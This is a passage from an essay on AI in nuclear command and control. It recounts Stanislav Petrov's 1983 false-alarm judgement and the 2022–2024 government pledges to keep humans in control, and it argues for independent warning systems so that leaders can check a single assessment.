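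Waiting brings back the risk of losing communications, the same risk that led the United States to pre-delegate nuclear authority and the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Giving leaders more time therefore depends partly on protecting their communications better.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but his report shaped what his superiors would believe. An AI system trained on past alarms might have reached the same answer faster, but it might also have been wrong with high confidence,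 because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack for it to learn from.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not made an equivalent public promise.

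The American wording is broader than the statement agreed with China because it also covers the information that a president receives. Neither text bans AI from early warning or planning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he wanted AI to help commanders handle data faster while people made the decisions. Both promises would still be kept if a president had six minutes to decide, a single assessment and no independent way to check it. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radars, and a second warning system that shares no software or sensors with the first would let a president make the same kind of check.
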